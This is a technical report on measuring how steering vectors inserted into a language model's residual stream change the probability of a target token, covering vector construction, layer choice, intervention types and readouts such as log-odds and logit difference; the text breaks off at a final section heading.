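# Measuring how steering vectors change the probability of a target token in language models

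## Concept directions and the probability of the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. As it runs, the network represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, suspect that many concepts, such as Paris, weddings or the truth of a statement, each correspond to a direction in the space of activations. A proposed direction of this kind is called a concept direction. To test one, researchers add it to the activations during a run, which makes it a steering vector, and measure how much the probability of a chosen token changes.

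### From a prompt to a probability

A tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "My sister has just moved to", into tokens. These are the entries of the model's fixed vocabulary, mostly common words and pieces of rarer ones. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in several early steering and intervention experiments, this vector has 1,600 numbers.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, so the vector at "to" can take in information from "sister" and "moved", and a feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. A network with this design is called a transformer. Both parts of a layer add their output to the vector at each position, and this running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. In the early layers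 it encodes little more than the current token, but by the last layer the vector at "to" encodes a prediction of the next token.

Getting from that last vector to probabilities takes three operations. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, multiplies it and yields one score per token, the logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total:

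$$z_y = \gamma(y)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}}), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $h_{\text{final}}$ the last residual-stream vector, $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding row for token $y$, and $z_y$ its logit.

In a made-up example with a four-token vocabulary, logits of 4 for "the", 3 for "London", 2 for "Paris" and 1.5 for "Tokyo" give softmax probabilities of about 63%, 23%, 8.5% and 5.2%. Raising only the "Paris" logit by 2 increases the probability of "Paris" to 41%. It also lowers the probability of "Tokyo" to 3.4%, although its logit is unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to one. The model normalises the final vector before computing the logits, so doubling that vector would barely change the probabilities. The effect of an added vector therefore depends on its size relative to the vector it is added to.

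### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that adding a vector might add a concept goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words. In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the idea's history in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Its present name spread after a 2022 paper on toy neural networks, and they count 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

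Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), reduced the hypothesis to two properties. The first is composition as addition: when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. The second is intensity as scaling: a concept that is present more strongly contributes a longer vector in the same direction. In symbols,

$$h = b + x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

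where $h$ is the activation, $b$ a constant offset, $W_i$ the direction of concept $i$ and $x_i$ its intensity. A sentence about rain in Paris would have sizeable coefficients on a Paris direction and a rain direction. If the formula holds, adding $\alpha W_{\text{Paris}}$ to $h$ turns the coefficient $x_{\text{Paris}}$ into $x_{\text{Paris}} + \alpha$ and leaves the rain alone.

A model's activations can represent more concepts than they have dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical framework in which the number of storable features grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even when a linear readout must recover each one. But when concepts outnumber dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so pushing the activation along one direction also moves it slightly along others.

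A prediction about probabilities follows. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates a definition by Kiho Park and colleagues, under which a direction $\bar\ell_m$ represents an attribute $m$ only if adding it makes the attribute more probable in the output:

$$\Pr(m = 1 \mid \ell + \alpha \bar\ell_m) > \Pr(m = 1 \mid \ell)$$

with $\ell$ the vector that summarises the context and $\alpha$ a positive number. Lee and colleagues point out a gap here. The theory behind this definition covers the last layer, where only the unembedding and softmax remain, whereas experimenters mostly find that interventions work best in the middle of the network. For a vector inserted at a middle layer, then, the inequality is something to check by experiment.

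There is a separate dispute about how much of a model's knowledge takes this form. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found days of the week arranged in a circle. This rules out the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction. The weak version, that some features are, is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs. For example, a claim about a Paris direction at a given layer of a given model, on a given list of prompts, is specific enough that it could be refuted.

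### Reading a concept versus using it

The older way to look for a concept is to train a probe. A researcher collects activations from texts that are and are not about Paris, labels them, and fits a simple classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$ to predict the label. High accuracy on new texts shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) criticized the probing work of the time because a probe measures a correlation between activations and a property without using the model's own predictions.

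One way to test whether a model uses a property is to delete the information about it and see how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and found that high probing accuracy does not mean that the model relies on the property for its predictions. This test depends on how cleanly the information is deleted. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared deletion methods. An older method failed a basic check in two cases out of three, because removing random directions hurt the model more than removing the supposedly important ones. Two newer and more precise methods passed the check.

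*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) uses a method that assigns every vocabulary token its own direction in the residual stream. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task based on short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. The word "Spanish" was readable from the activations at similar rates in all four tasks, but swapping the Spanish component for a French one changed the answers in only two. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence planted in the text.

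So the same readable direction drove the output in two tasks and had almost no effect in the other two. The model must have used some representation of Spanish to write Spanish, but evidently not this one. A null result is therefore evidence against a particular direction, but it leaves open whether the model uses the concept. The same researchers also swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. In 192 such swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, the expected new answer ranked first 76 times, and 101 times at double strength.

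Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. A steering vector is a displacement of the activations, and a probe is a rule that turns activations into a number. Changing the coordinates of all activations to $h' = Ah$ therefore turns the steering vector $v$ into $Av$ but the probe $w$ into $A^{-\top}w$.

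A two-dimensional example shows that the best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for inserting it. Suppose Paris has direction $(1,1)$ and rain has direction $(0,1)$. The dot product of an activation with the probe $w = (1,0)$ gives the exact intensity of Paris, regardless of the intensity of rain. But adding $w$ to the activation adds one unit of Paris and subtracts one unit of rain, since $(1,0) = (1,1) - (0,1)$.

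### The effect as a difference between two runs

An intervention tests use by changing the activation and watching the output. With a steering vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$, the causal effect on one prompt $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = m(x;\, h + \alpha v) - m(x;\, h)$$

where $m$ is whatever the researcher records, for instance the probability of "Paris". The first term comes from the steered run and the second from the unsteered run, the same prompt passed through the same model without the vector.

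In medicine, this quantity cannot be measured for a single patient, because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the drug. Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Trials compare groups instead, and studies without random assignment have to adjust for differences between the groups. Vig and colleagues noted that this problem does not arise in language models, because the experimenter can run the same input under any intervention. The forward pass is a fixed calculation, so if the researcher reads the probabilities directly instead of sampling text, the two runs differ only in the inserted vector and its effects, apart from rounding error.

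Inserting the Paris vector by hand avoids the confounding that would affect an observational comparison, because the researcher decides whether the vector is there, regardless of the prompt. In ordinary prompts, "Paris" would surely be more probable where the Paris direction is more active. But those prompts also mention France, the Seine and the Louvre, any of which could raise the probability without acting through the proposed direction.

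The two runs give the vector's effect on this prompt almost exactly, but they don't show which concept the vector represents. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the example of "king" and "queen". The difference between them might represent male versus female, words starting with k versus words starting with q, or neighbouring cards in a deck. Similarly, a vector built from texts about Paris could represent France, capital cities or tourism, or it could make the word "Paris" more likely without representing anything about the place. Attributing the measured effect to the concept of Paris is therefore an interpretation that needs separate evidence.

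### Where the method comes from

Vig and colleagues brought this kind of measurement to language models in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, which was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To find which parts of the network contributed to the effect, they kept "nurse" in the text and set a single neuron or attention head to the value it would have had with "man". The resulting change in the ratio was that component's indirect effect. A small share of the components accounted for much of the bias.

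Later work called this kind of transplant activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use an example close to the one in this report. They store activations from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then copy one of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" becomes more probable relative to "Rome", the copied activation carried relevant information. Every activation they insert in this setup comes from a real run.

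A steering vector has no such guarantee. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for one short prompt from those for another (such as "Love" minus "Hate"), multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt. They compared GPT-2 XL's log-probabilities with and without a wedding vector over about 500,000 tokens of web text. The tokens whose log-probabilities rose most were mainly about weddings, while those whose log-probabilities fell most had no obvious theme and changed less. Turner and colleagues considered the method's success stronger evidence than probing could give, because it showed the model using the information. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the vector in a sensible way, but it did not test whether they rely on that direction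 without steering.

Researchers have since run similar tests on many other concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and political leaning. Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran such tests on truth in *The Geometry of Truth*.

### The running example: a Paris direction

The rest of this report uses the example of a researcher who has a candidate direction for Paris and a list of neutral prompts, such as "My sister has just moved to" and "Next year's meeting will be in". Each prompt could naturally continue with a city, but nothing in the text points to a particular one. "The Eiffel Tower is in" would be a bad choice because a competent model already puts most of its probability on "Paris", which leaves little room for the vector to increase it.

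The vector should raise the probability of the target token, "Paris", but not that of the control token, "Tokyo". The two are comparable because both are frequently mentioned capitals. The researcher also checks that the model's tokenizer encodes each name as a single token, so that one probability covers the whole name.

For illustration, suppose "Paris" and "Tokyo" each have a probability of 2% in the unsteered run. If steering raises "Paris" to 12% and "Tokyo" falls to 1.8%, the drop in "Tokyo" is about what the softmax alone would cause, and the vector looks specific to Paris. If "Paris" rises to 12% and "Tokyo" to 11%, the vector has probably inserted something broader, like "capital city" or "name a place", and measuring only "Paris" would have missed this. If neither probability changes, the direction may be wrong, or the researcher may have inserted the vector at an unsuitable layer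 or made it too short to have an effect.

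## Building the direction and inserting it

To get a candidate Paris direction, a researcher usually runs the model on texts that involve Paris and on similar texts that don't, then compares the activations. This gives one vector per layer. The researcher then chooses where and how to insert the direction into the model.

### Collecting the activations

*Steering Awareness* (2025) recorded the activation at the last token of "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average activation for 152 neutral words. For Paris, other cities make a better baseline, because subtracting neutral words would leave in whatever all cities have in common, and the probability of "Tokyo" might rise along with that of "Paris". But Tokyo should be left out of the baseline, because subtracting its activations would tend to lower the probability of "Tokyo" by construction, making it a poor control token.

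A text has one activation per token, so the researcher also has to choose which token's activation to use, and a poor choice can make a concept seem impossible to steer. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) built vectors for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and compared four formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Vectors for fears, such as a fear of marriage, worked 74.5% of the time when built from activations at the first of these tokens and 9% to 12% of the time at the other three. Vectors for moods worked least often at the first token, 72.5% of the time, compared with up to 99% at the others.

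Reading at the word "Paris" itself is risky because the activation there encodes which word it is as well as what it means. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word of statements about cities sometimes clustered by that word (all statements ending in "China" together, for example), so they read at the full stop instead. Reading at a fixed index is another error. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), this often picked up padding or the end-of-sequence token, so the researchers switched to looking for a named token.

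### Averaging the differences

The simplest direction is the difference of class means. With $D^+$ the set of activations from Paris texts and $D^-$ the set from the other texts,

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{h \in D^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{h \in D^-} h$$

The contrastive-pair mean uses $N$ matched pairs, such as the same sentence about Paris and about Madrid:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

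With one activation per text, the two formulas give the same vector for the same pairs, since the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. The benefit of pairing comes from the texts, because whatever the two texts in a pair share cancels out. The formulas can differ when texts contribute several activations each. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) average within each text first, so that texts with many relevant tokens don't dominate. Nguyen and Leng scale every difference to length one before summing, which stops a few large differences from dominating.

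The pair mean is the single shift that minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) similarly derives the difference of class means from the least-squares linear prediction of the activations from the labels.

Other researchers use a principal component, a direction along which the activations or their differences vary most. Maximizing variance doesn't ensure that the direction represents the concept, and its sign is arbitrary. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, therefore computed 150 components for each layer, kept the one that best separated two languages, and used the language labels to choose its sign.

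Averaging cancels only the features that are balanced between the two sets. If the Paris texts mention France more often, the vector will also encode France. One way to balance the data is to include Lyon and Marseille among the other cities. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) read activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer. They randomised whether A or B was the positive option, because the vector could otherwise have encoded the letter.

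### Why a good classifier can be a poor steering vector

A probe's weight vector is another candidate. Logistic regression finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \Big[y_i \log \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot h_i + b)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for Paris texts and 0 for the others, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into a probability. This rewards correct, confident labels. It does not require $w$ to point from the other texts towards the Paris texts.

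Marks and Tegmark illustrate the problem with a truth feature, which has direction $\theta_t$, and a second feature, which varies independently of truth and has a direction $\theta_f$ that is not perpendicular to $\theta_t$. The second feature's variation makes true and false statements harder to separate when their activations are projected onto $\theta_t$, so logistic regression reduces its errors by tilting $w$ away from $\theta_f$. The difference of means still recovers $\theta_t$, because the second feature has the same average in both classes and cancels.

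They also prove a formula for the tilt. If both classes are normally distributed around their means $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then with unlimited data

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot within a class. If activations vary equally in all directions, the two methods agree.

The earlier toy example, with Paris at $(1,1)$ and rain at $(0,1)$, shows how large the tilt can be. Suppose the variance within each class is 0.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second, mostly because some texts mention rain. The difference of means is $(1,1)$, the Paris direction. Logistic regression gives a multiple of $(10,1)$, about 39 degrees from the Paris direction. Since $(10,1) = 10\,(1,1) - 9\,(0,1)$, adding this vector inserts ten units of Paris and removes nine units of rain.

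Chen and colleagues compared a mean-difference vector with a probe's direction on Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote a heading before each step, such as reasoning or running code. They subtracted the average activation at code headings from the average at reasoning headings to get the mean difference, so adding it should discourage tool use. The probe separated the two kinds of heading perfectly, while the mean difference made some errors. But when they scaled the vectors to the same length and added them on 200 new maths problems, the model made 0.235 tool calls per problem with the mean difference and 1.235 with the probe's direction, compared with 1.68 with a random direction.

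In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap across 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models. Probes and mean differences detected concepts about equally well, with average scores of 0.940 and 0.942 out of 1. Steering with the mean difference scored an average of 0.239, compared with 0.098 for the probe, when a language model rated the generated text from 0 to 2. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions mostly followed the same pattern.

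The tilt is sometimes small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide. For compassion, it was 0.98 or 0.99 in both models tested. For honesty, it was 0.94 in a Llama model but 0.80 in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more. Computing both vectors and their cosine takes almost no extra work, and a low value is a reason not to insert the probe's weights.

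### Sparse autoencoders and gradient descent

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled texts. It is a separate network, trained to rebuild each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty that keeps most entries of $a$ at zero. Each entry has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which is its contribution to the activation. The researcher adds the decoder vector to steer the model, but first has to find the entry for Paris, if there is one. When Wu and colleagues chose the entry that best detected each concept in labelled data, instead of relying on automatically generated descriptions, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from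 0.165 to 0.157.

It is also possible to search directly for a vector that makes the target more probable. Subramani and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, started from a random vector, added it inside GPT-2 and adjusted it by gradient descent to make a chosen sentence more likely. For "Paris" and $N$ training prompts $x_i$, the loss to minimise is

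$$L(v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{Paris} \mid x_i;\, h+v)$$

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second term that makes the model's original output less likely.

Minimising $L$ maximises the quantity that the experiment is supposed to measure. With a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, gradient descent can adjust 4,096 numbers. It will probably find a vector that raises the probability of "Paris" on twenty prompts, whether or not that vector is related to how the model represents the city. A high probability on those prompts therefore shows only that the optimisation worked, and new prompts are needed to test whether the effect carries over. Even if it does, the vector may simply favour the word "Paris", since the loss refers only to that word.

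With any method, more than one vector may steer the same behaviour. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of training prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well.

### Finding the layer and position

Before building any direction, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which layers and positions to examine. Their prompt gave two labelled examples, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true. They patched residual-stream vectors from the true version into the false version, one layer and position at a time, and each time recorded the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

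In LLaMA-2-13B, copying had a large effect at three places. Vectors at the city's name probably represented the city. Vectors at the end of the prompt encoded the answer, since putting them directly through the unembedding gave words like "true". The third place, between these two, was the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the vectors there held the truth of the whole statement, and inserted their directions there. Where a model stores information can depend on the statement's topic. LLaMA-2-70B stored information at the full stop for statements about cities, but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

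For the Paris direction, the researcher could patch between Zhang and Nanda's Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. With 40 layers and 8 tokens, this takes 320 patched runs, one for each layer at each token. A neutral prompt like "My sister has just moved to" has no landmark, so the only results that apply to it are the layers at which information about the city reaches the last token. Those layers are a sensible place to start inserting the direction.

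Researchers then choose the layer by trying each candidate on a set of test prompts. Tan and colleagues tested every layer and chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Chen and colleagues chose layers between 45% and 60% of the way through the network in their five models.

Researchers can add the vector at the last token of the prompt, at every token, or only at the positions identified by patching. At the last token, it changes the hidden state that the model uses to predict the next token. At earlier tokens, it can affect that prediction only through attention in later layers, so adding it there after the final layer would have no effect. Researchers who study longer outputs often steer each generated token as well, but this doesn't apply when measuring only the next token's probability, because the model hasn't generated any tokens yet.

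Adding the vector at more positions also makes the intervention stronger. In tests by Gao and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the smallest multiplier that made most outputs incoherent was 80 when they steered only the last prompt token, 5 when they steered all prompt tokens, and 3 when they steered all prompt and output tokens.

### Adding, projecting out and replacing

Let $u = v/\lVert v\rVert$ be the direction scaled to length one. The dot product $u\cdot h$ is then the activation's coordinate along it. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever its coordinate was:

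$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Projecting out removes the coordinate and leaves everything perpendicular to $u$ alone:

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u$$

This sets the coordinate to zero, which may be far from normal. Suppose, for illustration, that it averages 8 in ordinary texts and 10 in texts about Paris. Setting it to zero changes a Paris text by 10, when a change of 2 would make it ordinary. Srivastav's version sets the coordinate to its average instead, with $\mu$ the mean activation:

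$$h' = h - \big(u\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,u$$

The difference of means is also a better choice than a probe's weights for projecting out a concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that projecting out the difference of means removes all the information about the concept that a linear probe could read. Projecting out one probe's weights disables that probe, but in general another probe could still recover the concept.

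Replacement sets the coordinate to a chosen value $c$, such as its average in texts about Paris:

$$h' = h + (c - u\cdot h)\,u$$

To exchange two concepts, say Madrid and Paris, the researcher swaps their coordinates. If $u_M$ and $u_P$ are perpendicular and of length one,

$$h' = h + (u_M\cdot h - u_P\cdot h)(u_P - u_M)$$

If they are not perpendicular, the two coordinates have to be solved for together.

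Adding the direction and projecting it out need different prompts. Addition works on neutral prompts, where it tests whether the direction can produce "Paris". Projecting out needs prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the model already favours "Paris", to test whether it stops doing so. Chen and colleagues used both operations. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B made an average of 1.93 tool calls without steering, 0.35 after they added their vector and 2.25 after they projected it out. Opposite effects like these are better evidence than an increase or a decrease alone, which general disruption of the model could also cause.

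### Separate data for building, choosing and scoring

A researcher who tries 40 layers and 7 strengths has 280 results to choose from. Even if they were all independent noise, the best would on average be almost three standard deviations above zero. The final score must therefore come from text that was not used to choose the settings or build the vector. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to score it. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used half of the test instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths for each concept and the other half to score it.

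A random split can leave near-copies of the same prompt on both sides. If "My sister has just moved to" is used to choose the layer, "My brother has just moved to" is barely a new test. Keeping each sentence pattern on one side of the split, or drawing the two sides from different sources, is safer. Srivastav built language directions from one collection of translated texts and scored them on another. Marks and Tegmark built truth directions from statements about cities and scored them on statements about Spanish words.

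With the vector and settings fixed, one measurement takes two forward passes:

```
# v:                 from the building texts
# layer, pos, alpha: chosen on the validation prompts
# prompt:            from the scoring prompts
# target, control:   token ids of " Paris" and " Tokyo"
#                    (with the leading space, if the tokenizer uses one)

function measure(prompt, v, layer, pos, alpha, target, control):
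    tokens  = tokenize(prompt)
    base    = forward(tokens)               # unsteered run

    function edit(h):                       # h: residual stream at this layer
        h[pos] = h[pos] + alpha * v         # or project out, or replace
        return h

    steered = forward(tokens, edit at layer)

    p0 = softmax(base.logits[last])         # last = final prompt token
    p1 = softmax(steered.logits[last])
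    return p0[target], p1[target], p0[control], p1[control]
```

With `alpha = 0`, both runs should return the same probabilities. If they don't, the code that inserts the vector is changing something else.

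## Choosing what to record: probability, log-probability or logit difference

For each prompt, the code above returns the probabilities of "Paris" and "Tokyo" with and without the vector. Researchers combine these four numbers in several ways, and the choice can make the same vector look strong or useless.

### Five readouts

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the target's probability in the unsteered and steered runs, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the control's. The simplest readout is the change in probability, $p_1 - p_0$. Three others use natural logarithms:

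$$\Delta\log p = \log p_1 - \log p_0$$

$$\Delta\text{log-odds} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

$$\Delta\text{LD} = \log\frac{p_1}{q_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{q_0}$$

LD stands for logit difference, although no logits appear in the last formula. To see why it is the right name, take the logarithm of the softmax for each token. With $z_t$ and $z_c$ the logits of the target and the control,

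$$\log p = z_t - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad \log q = z_c - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The target token's probability $p$ and the comparison token's probability $q$ have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels when $\log q$ is subtracted from $\log p$, leaving the logit difference, $\log p - \log q = z_t - z_c$. This difference stays the same when a steering vector raises both logits equally, for instance by favouring cities in general, or when it changes only the logits of other tokens. The target's logit alone is a poor measure because adding 1 to every logit would raise it without changing any probability.

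The log-odds compare the target with all other tokens together:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_t - \log\sum_{k\neq t} e^{z_k}$$

If the vector adds 2 to the target's logit and changes no other, the log-odds rise by exactly 2, whatever the starting probability.

The fifth readout is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary. With $P_0$ and $P_1$ the unsteered and steered distributions,

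$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_1) = \sum_y P_0(y)\,\log\frac{P_0(y)}{P_1(y)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, regardless of which tokens became more probable.

The table shows all five for the two invented outcomes from the running example. In both, the probability of "Paris" rises from 2% to 12%. The KL values assume that all tokens other than the two cities keep their relative proportions.

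| Readout | "Tokyo" falls from 2% to 1.8% | "Tokyo" rises from 2% to 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability of "Paris" | +10 points | +10 points |
| Change in log-probability of "Paris" | +1.79 | +1.79 |
| Change in log-odds of "Paris" | +1.90 | +1.90 |
| Change in logit difference | +1.90 | +0.09 |
| KL divergence | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The three readouts that use only the target have the same values for a vector specific to Paris and a vector for cities in general. The logit difference distinguishes the two vectors. The KL divergence does too, but it would also be large for a vector that made the model write gibberish. It works better as a measure of side effects if the researcher first removes "Paris" from both distributions and rescales the rest to sum to one. It is then practically zero for the Paris vector and 0.07 for the city vector.

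### The same push at different starting points

Suppose a vector raises the target's log-odds by 2 on three prompts that start from very different probabilities:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0073 | +0.006 | +1.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | +0.38 | +0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.9986 | +0.009 | +0.01 |

The change in probability is about 60 times larger on the middle prompt than on the first. This is because, when only the target's logit changes, the slope of its probability with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The slope of the log-probability is $1-p$, so the log-probability changes by almost as much as the logit while the target is rare and flattens, or saturates, once the target is likely.

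*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows both effects in GPT-2 medium, using a prompt that asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Around layer 17, the logit difference rose modestly while the probability of the right answer jumped. After that layer, the log-probability and the probability levelled off. The rank of the right answer among all tokens changed abruptly around layer 15 and hardly at all elsewhere, which is typical of threshold-based metrics.

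They argue that logits are the more natural unit for a transformer. Apart from the normalisation, the logit difference is a linear function of the final residual-stream vector, so each layer's contribution adds to it. A part of the network can therefore easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it cannot easily add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the change in probability depends on what every other part has contributed. The argument is weaker for a steering vector inserted at a middle layer, since the vector also changes the outputs of later layers, and not necessarily in proportion to its size.

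Saturation matters most when a researcher averages over prompts. If half the prompts start at 0.1% and half at 50%, the vector in the table raises the probability by 19 points on average, and nearly all of that increase comes from the prompts that start at 50%. Averaging the change in log-odds gives both halves equal weight.

Equal weight has a drawback too. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6 to the log-odds, more than twice the push in the table, yet the model would still almost never write "Paris". Probabilities are a better guide to what the model will produce. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how language models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both kinds of readout for this reason. Probabilities compare the target with the rest of the vocabulary, and they can be compared between models whose logits have different scales. They also help to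 separate a change in the chosen tokens from a shift in all the logits at once.

### How the choice of readout changed results in activation patching

The best-known comparison of readouts is Zhang and Nanda's 2023 study of activation patching. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts like the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair and copied the outputs of feed-forward networks, five layers at a time, from one run of GPT-2 XL into another. They wanted to know at which token of the landmark's name the model retrieves the fact. According to an earlier hypothesis, this happens at the last token.

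When the second run replaced the name, the total effect at the name's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens measured in probability, but only 1.22 times measured in logit difference. When the second run instead added random noise to the name, the ratios were 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference. With noise, therefore, the last token had the larger total effect in probability, but the middle tokens had the larger total effect in logit difference.

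Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small tends to continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads that make this answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect. The run they patched into already gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. The threshold for a negative effect was −0.027, and one of the two heads was missed because it scored −0.022. When the run they patched into used unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005 and measuring probability detected neither head, whereas the logit difference still detected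 both.

The floor at zero probability also affects steering measurements. On a neutral prompt where "Paris" starts at 2%, steering that adds 2 to its log-odds raises the probability by 11 points, but steering that subtracts 2 lowers it by only 1.7. A researcher who tested the vector in both directions and recorded probabilities could easily conclude that it promotes "Paris" much better than it suppresses it, although the log-odds change by the same amount in each direction.

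Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference and advised against probability. They tested models of at most 6 billion parameters, and they transplanted activations between prompts rather than using steering vectors.

Later work has mostly supported them. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested the choice for a steering vector directly. They wanted to find the connections inside a model that carry the vector's effect on a generated text. At each position in the text, they took the token that the steered model ranked first and the token that the unsteered model ranked first, and used the difference between their logits. Since a steering vector changes the whole distribution, they worried that two tokens might not be enough, and repeated the analysis with a directional KL divergence:

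$$m = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{unsteered}}\,\|\,P') - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{steered}}\,\|\,P')$$

Here $P'$ is the output when only some of the connections carry the vector's effect. Unlike the ordinary KL divergence, $m$ is high only if the output has moved both away from the unsteered distribution and towards the steered one. The connections chosen with the two readouts reproduced the steered behaviour almost equally well. This is good evidence that the logit difference is enough for ranking connections, but weaker evidence that it is enough for measuring how large a vector's effect is.

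### When the logit difference rises and the target falls

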